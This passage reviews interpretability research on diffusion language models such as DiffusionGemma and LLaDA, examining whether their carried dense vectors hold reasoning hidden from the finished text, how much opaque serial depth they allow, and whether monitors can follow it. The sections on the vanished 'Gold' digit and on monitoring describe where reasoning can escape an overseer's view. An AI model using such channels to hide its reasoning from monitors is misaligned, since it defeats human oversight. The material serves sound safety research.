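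In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLaDA-1.5 and Dream, which receive no step number as input, keep track of how far denoising has come. They trained a probe for each layer to estimate, from a single token's hidden state, the share of positions already filled. In LLaDA, the probes explained more than half of the variation in that share at every layer.

Rulli and colleagues then checked whether the models use this signal. They averaged the hidden states at each stage of denoising, which gave 100 vectors per layer, and used them to shift the model's sense of progress:

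$$\tilde{h} = h - \mu_{\text{now}} + \mu_{\text{target}}$$

Shifting a late layer toward a later stage made the model more confident, and shifting it toward an earlier stage made it less confident. Random vectors of the same size changed the predictions about half as much and in no consistent direction.

I is exactly zero, even though the probe detects the signal and the model uses it. The share of filled positions can be computed by counting the masks on the canvas, and neither model carries a hidden state from one step to the next, so each pass computes the share again.

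Testing whether the state predicts future words has the same problem. Zhong and colleagues could predict many of the missing words from LLaDA's hidden states at blank positions, more accurately in later layers. He and colleagues found on puzzles that masked models also use what they compute at the blanks. The sampler still discards those results after each pass.

A fair probe therefore needs a baseline that has access to the canvas. The best baseline is a second probe, trained on hidden states that the model has just computed from the canvas alone. A weak baseline would make the carried state seem to hold more than it does. If the probe on the carried state predicts later words better than a strong baseline, the state holds something that one fresh pass doesn't supply. The probe of MetaState's memory had no such baseline.

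### Patching across steps

In activation patching, researchers copy a vector from one run into another and watch how the output changes. To apply this across denoising steps, they would copy all or part of the carried state from a run on one problem into a run on a slightly different problem.

An experimenter can choose problems so that the answer shows what the state contained. For example, the receiving run works on 17 × 6 + 5 and the donor run on 17 × 7 + 2. After the first step, before either run has written any digits, the experimenter replaces the receiver's state with the donor's.

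| Answer of the receiving run | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 107 (102 + 5) | The model ignored or overwrote the donor's state |
| 121 (119 + 2) | The state carried the donor's draft of the final answer |
| 124 (119 + 5) | The state carried the intermediate result 119, and the next pass added its own 5 |

Only the last outcome would show a calculation running across steps without being written down. Copying the state one position at a time would then show where the 119 is stored. As a control, researchers could add a random vector of the same size, as Rulli and colleagues did.

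An answer of 107 is hard to interpret because the prompt still contains 17 × 6, and the model may rely on that instead of the state. Later layers can also undo a change made earlier in the network. When Rulli and colleagues shifted LLaDA's representation of progress at layer 6, later layers had reversed most of the change by the top of the network, except for the most extreme shifts. A patch can therefore fail at one layer or step even though the model uses the information elsewhere.

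Engels and colleagues list patching across denoising steps as an open problem for DiffusionGemma, and no such study seems to have appeared since. They cite encouraging results on CODI, an autoregressive model trained to reason in continuous vectors, where patching changed the model's behavior as expected.

### How predictions change over a run

The Loopholing paper takes a less direct approach and measures how the model's predictions change as denoising proceeds. It uses two measures, both averaged over the L positions:

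$$D_{\text{TKL}}(t) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \text{KL}\big(p^i_{t+20/T}\,\|\,p^i_t\big), \qquad H_{\text{TPE}}(t) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} H(p^i_t)$$

Temporal KL divergence measures how much the model's word probabilities at a position have changed over the last 20 steps. Token-prediction entropy measures how uncertain the model is at the current step. Suppose the model gives "sat" a probability of 0.6 and "slept" 0.4 for a blank, and 20 steps later gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence at that position is 0.45 bits, and the entropy has fallen from 0.97 to 0.47 bits.

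Jo and colleagues tracked both measures over runs of 1,024 steps and report them as curves, without values for particular steps. The Loopholing models changed their predictions more than the models without a carried state in the first half of denoising, and less in the second half. Their entropy was lower throughout. Jo and colleagues describe the first half as a search for a topic, followed by a phase in which the carried state keeps the model from wavering.

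That reading is plausible, but neither measure isolates the state's effect. A model that simply made sharper predictions would also have lower entropy, and its predictions would probably change less toward the end of the run. The 20-step comparison also mixes two causes, because MDLM's random rule fills about 20 positions over those steps, and each new word changes the predictions for the other positions.

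One test is to track the model's predictions across idle steps, when the sampler fills in no tokens. The masked version of Loopholing, like MDLM, doesn't receive the noise level as an input, so any change in its predictions across an idle step must come through the hidden state. If the predictions settled after one or two extra passes over an unchanged canvas, the state would be giving the network little more than a second look at the text. If they kept improving over many such passes, the model would be carrying a long calculation forward. A developer could extend the idle steps by holding the canvas fixed for as many passes as the test requires.

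## What was found in DiffusionGemma's carried state?

DiffusionGemma suits such tests because its weights are public and its dense vectors are computed directly from word probabilities, which a person can print. Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which built the model, cut the vectors down to a few words, checked whether the model still worked, and looked at the words that remained.

### How Google DeepMind made the model

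Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma in June 2026. It made the model by converting Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive mixture-of-experts model. Gemma 4 26B A4B sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so it uses about 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the conversion used less than a tenth as many tokens as training the original model.

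In the first stage, the developers replaced a random share of the tokens in 256-token blocks and trained the model to restore them. Google's code for further fine-tuning trains the self-conditioning input the same way Chen and colleagues did. After the first stage, the model wrote well only with many steps, up to 192 per canvas. With 48 steps, it often repeated one token in a loop.

The second stage combined reinforcement learning with distillation. The model generated answers in many steps, and training rewarded good answers while teaching the model to reach the same quality in fewer steps. Tokens written per pass rose from 5 to nearly 20, and the average score on two hard benchmarks rose by 10 points. Training also made the model more certain at each step. That probably makes the vectors easier to read, since a vector blends several words only where the model is undecided.

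### One denoising step

Each step takes in 256 tokens and 256 soft embeddings, one pair per position. A small extra network with 7.8 million parameters transforms the soft embeddings. A typical run stops after about 12 steps, when the sampler's temperature has fallen only to 0.71.

The sampler draws a candidate word at every position and must then decide which candidates to keep. It computes the entropy H of the probabilities at each position and sorts the positions from the most certain to the least certain. It keeps the first k positions, where k is the largest number that satisfies

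$$\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} H_{(j)} \le 0.1$$

A position therefore keeps its word if the entropies of all the more certain positions add up to no more than 0.1. Every other position gets a random token. Here is the rule on a canvas of five positions, with invented probabilities:

| Position | Likeliest words | Entropy | Sum of lower entropies | Canvas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the (0.999), a (0.001) | 0.008 | 0 | the |
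| 2 | cat (0.995), dog (0.005) | 0.031 | 0.008 | cat |
| 3 | likes (0.98), loves (0.02) | 0.098 | 0.039 | likes |
| 4 | warm (0.97), cold (0.03) | 0.135 | 0.137 | invoice |
| 5 | milk (0.60), soup (0.40) | 0.673 | 0.272 | green |

The model gave "warm" a probability of 97%, but the sampler still replaced it. The real canvas has 256 positions that share the same entropy allowance of 0.1, so most of the canvas is noise in the early steps. If no position has an entropy below 0.1, the sampler keeps only one word.

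The words "invoice" and "green" are unrelated to the model's predictions, so only the vectors preserve its guesses at these two positions. In the next pass, the vectors probably also help the model distinguish noise from words it has decided on, because "green" on the canvas doesn't match a vector that points to "milk" and "soup".

The sampler applies the rule again at every step, so it can withdraw a word it kept earlier. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded which positions the sampler accepted in 600 responses. They counted 4,524 withdrawals, an average of 7.5 per response, though the median was 2 and 220 responses had none. They describe the withdrawn positions as masked again, but DiffusionGemma has no mask symbol and fills them with random tokens.

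The loop stops early when the average entropy falls to 0.005 and the top word at every position is the same as in the previous step. The model then writes out the top words. A final pass stores the finished block in the KV cache, according to vLLM's *DiffusionGemma* (2026), a guide to running the model with the vLLM software.

### Two depths for the same model

Engels and colleagues used an automatic tool to compute upper bounds on opaque serial depth at a context length of 256,000 tokens. They ran it twice on DiffusionGemma, counting the vectors first as opaque and then as readable.

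| Model | Depth bound | Relative to Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1.0× |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors readable | 23,571 | 1.1× |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors opaque, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6× |

The ratio of 28.6 may understate the difference. In theory, depth should grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so 48 steps should give a ratio near 48. But the tool also counts a sort that mixture-of-experts models use to route tokens to their sub-networks. Engels and colleagues explain that this sort only saves time and doesn't really add depth. Counting it seems to inflate the figure for Gemma 4 26B A4B considerably, since the larger Gemma 4 31B, which has no experts, has a bound of only 13,750.

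But at the usual 12 to 16 steps, the opaque figure would be only about 150,000 to 200,000, or seven to ten times Gemma's depth. Harder tasks take more steps. The *Technical Report* gives averages of 9.1 steps on grade-school math and 17.1 on competitive programming, so the chain tends to be longest where hidden reasoning would be most useful.

Using more denoising steps doesn't necessarily mean a model is doing more reasoning. Before fine-tuning on Sudoku, DiffusionGemma used an average of 40.65 steps per puzzle and solved none. After fine-tuning, it solved 84.4% in an average of 10.72 steps.

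### Cutting the vectors down to words

To test whether the lower depth figure is justified, Engels and colleagues cut the soft embedding down to its most likely words at every position and step. One version kept the top k words, and another kept every word with a probability of at least p.

The retained words kept their exact probabilities, and the intervention spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose a position has "milk" at 0.60, "soup" at 0.38 and 0.02 scattered over thousands of unlikely words. With a threshold of 3%, "milk" and "soup" keep their values, and each of the other 262,000 or so words gets a probability of less than one in ten million. This erases any message encoded in the small differences between the unlikely words' probabilities.

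The researchers tested the restricted model on coding, math competition and graduate-level science questions, with its chain of thought switched on. Keeping the eight most likely words at each position, or all words above 3% probability, was enough to match the unrestricted model's scores. Stricter limits tended to lower the scores, so the model apparently uses more than the single most likely word, but it doesn't need the least likely ones.

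A printout of DiffusionGemma's full probabilities is better evidence of what the model carries between steps than a decoder could provide for a compressed latent. DiffusionGemma computes the carried vector from those probabilities, so the printout contains everything in the vector, whereas LaDiR's decoder may decode a vector incorrectly.

Even after the cut to eight words per position, the carried state can hold a lot of information. Choosing eight words out of 262,000 takes about 129 bits, and eight probabilities at 16 bits each add another 128. Over 256 positions, that comes to about 66,000 bits, 14 times what the canvas tokens can hold. This is only an upper limit, but the experiment left the retained probabilities unchanged, so it doesn't rule out a signal in them. The rounding check suggested above for soft-masking would also work here.

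The probabilities carry information that the words don't. Asaria and colleagues tested whether the model's certainty when it accepted words predicted a correct final answer. On math problems, a correct response had the higher certainty in about 75% of comparisons with an incorrect one, where chance is 50%. On factual questions the figure was 47%, no better than chance. The canvas shows later steps only the accepted words. The vector also shows them how sure the model was, which isn't sinister but wouldn't appear in a list of the words alone.

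Engels and colleagues list as an open question which problems the restricted model does worse on. Those problems would be the best place to look for reasoning that depends on the missing part of the vectors.

### Which words the vectors held

A vector made of words is only readable if the words make sense. Engels and colleagues therefore generated responses to 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and let the model run all 48 steps on each canvas. They took the words that survived the cut and sorted each into the first category that applied:

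- It is the word that ended up at that position.
- It is a word that ended up within ten positions on either side.
- It is similar to the final word at that position, meaning that it is among the 50 nearest neighbors of that word's embedding.
- It is similar to a final word nearby.
- It is something else, which the researchers counted as uninterpretable.

With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the words fell into one of the first four categories, even in the first steps. (The paper's text gives the threshold as 0.03 and a caption gives it as 0.3, but the lower figure matches the benchmark test.) With the top eight words, many more fell into the last category, especially late in the run, when the model usually gives one word nearly all the probability and the other seven are little more than noise. Engels and colleagues note that this noise could still carry opaque reasoning when the top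 eight words are kept, so the 3% threshold is more useful.

Together, the categories cover at most about 1,070 words for each position, or 0.4% of the vocabulary, so a word chosen at random would almost never qualify. But common words and punctuation would often qualify by chance, because a window of 21 positions usually contains a comma and a "the". The paper gives no baseline for these chance matches.

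The result is consistent with the vectors being drafts of the answer. For example, when asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model predicted after one step that every position beyond the 55th would be empty, and its response came to 50 tokens. In other cases, the model predicted a word before its exact position. When describing a function that checks for balanced brackets, it first spread the word "bracket" over several neighboring positions, then settled on the right ones.

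The vectors can also hold two versions of a passage at once. Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. At step 3 the model split its probability about equally between a one-digit and a two-digit answer. Since a two-digit answer takes an extra position, every later word appeared in two adjacent positions. By step 4 the model had settled on a one-digit answer, 9, and by step 7, with the reasoning filled in, it had corrected this to 8.

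A canvas could hold only one of the two versions at a time, so keeping both is a real use of the dense vectors, though a mild one, because the versions differ mainly in spacing. The researchers looked for cases where the model kept two passages with quite different meanings and found no convincing example. In such a case, a reader would see the words of both passages but might not be able to tell which belonged together, because the model stores each position's probabilities separately.

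### The digit that became "Gold"

One example from the same paper is harder to reconcile with reading only the answer. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence, and to replace any 3 in the units place with the word "Gold". In a made-up version where each number is the sum of the two before it, 4 and 9 are followed by 13, 22 and 35. The correct output is "4, 9, 1Gold, 22, 35", which leaves out the 13 that the model needs to get 22.

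DiffusionGemma sometimes solved the task, often by writing the 3 first and replacing it with "Gold" once the later numbers had stabilized. The calculation used the 3, which doesn't appear in the final text. Engels and colleagues say that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger autoregressive model from the same company, can't do this task without a chain of thought. In some failed attempts by DiffusionGemma, "Gold" stayed the second or third choice and never replaced the digit, perhaps because the model has trouble undoing an early, confident prediction.

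The researchers saw this by following the model's top predictions from step to step. They don't report changing the 3 partway through a run to see whether the later numbers changed, so the claim that the model used the 3 is based on the order of events. That order is suggestive, but the model could also have computed 22 directly from 4 and 9.

The predictions also don't show how the 3 reached the next step. If the sampler accepted the 3, the canvas carried it, and a model that can revise its tokens could do the same without dense vectors. If the sampler replaced it with a random token, only the vector carried it. In both cases, an overseer could read the 3 in the saved predictions but not in the finished text.

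The example also shows a weakness in the word count. The vanished 3 in the made-up sequence was an intermediate result, but the count would classify it as a nearby final word because the final text has a 3 a few positions later, in 35. The 85% figure shows that most of the words in the vectors are recognizable, but the final text may not reveal what the model used them for.

### Can a monitor still follow the reasoning?

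Engels and colleagues also had a monitor read full responses from DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 and try to infer facts about the reasoning behind them, such as whether a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. The monitor did about equally well with both models.

These responses ran over many canvases. DiffusionGemma passes only finished text between canvases, so much of the reasoning was written out in order, as in an ordinary model. The tests therefore give little evidence about how well a monitor could follow reasoning that fits within 256 positions, where the vectors operate. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests on single canvases. DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4 in every test, but shorter chains are usually harder to monitor, so this doesn't explain the good result.

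The researchers had to leave out six of the 12 datasets in the public suite. In five, at least one model hardly reacted to the change in its prompt. The sixth was the only one that checks whether a model lies about completing a task, and DiffusionGemma never lied. The comparison therefore can't show whether a monitor would catch DiffusionGemma misbehaving.

Within a canvas, a word's position in the finished text is also a poor guide to when the model settled on it. Asaria and colleagues measured how closely the order in which the sampler accepted words matched their order in the text, on a scale where 1 means strictly left to right and 0 means no relation. Math, code and ordinary prose scored between 0.43 and 0.60, while JSON, a structured data format, scored −0.04. When Engels and colleagues asked for a Python function, the model wrote the main loop before the variables and comments that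 come earlier in the code. A saved run would show this order, but a 12-step run over four canvases produces about 12,000 guesses, even counting only one word per position at each step, for a text of about 1,000 words and word pieces. A monitor that reads them all would cost much more to run than one that reads only the finished text.

### How far the result carries

The *Technical Report* cites both studies for the statement that the vectors "map robustly to an interpretable token bottleneck", and that this preserves the model's "algorithmic transparency". The claim about the bottleneck fairly represents what Engels and colleagues found, at least for the tasks they tested. The claim about algorithmic transparency goes further than they do. They use the term for understanding how a model arrives at its answer, as opposed to reading its intermediate states, and they describe their work on it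 as initial case studies. Asaria and colleagues measured the order and certainty of accepted tokens, which doesn't show what the vectors contain.

Engels and colleagues also warn that the result may depend on how Google DeepMind built and trained this model, whose vectors are averages of word embeddings, while Loopholing's are hidden states. They expect that a large amount of reinforcement learning on final answers could make the vectors much more opaque. DiffusionGemma's vectors remained readable after some of this training, but the training also pushed the model to finish in few steps with little uncertainty. Training that rewarded only correct answers and allowed any number of steps would put less pressure on the model to keep its vectors close to single words.

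Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research know this evidence and call such interpretability work worthwhile, but in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* they still rate the model's hidden depth as high. They doubt that such tools can replace a written chain of thought, especially in larger models, but this is a prediction and they present no experiment to support it. Results from DiffusionGemma can't show whether they are right, because it is small compared with the best current systems and its vectors are among the easiest to turn into words. Repeating the truncation test on a larger model, trained for longer on rewards alone, would check their prediction.
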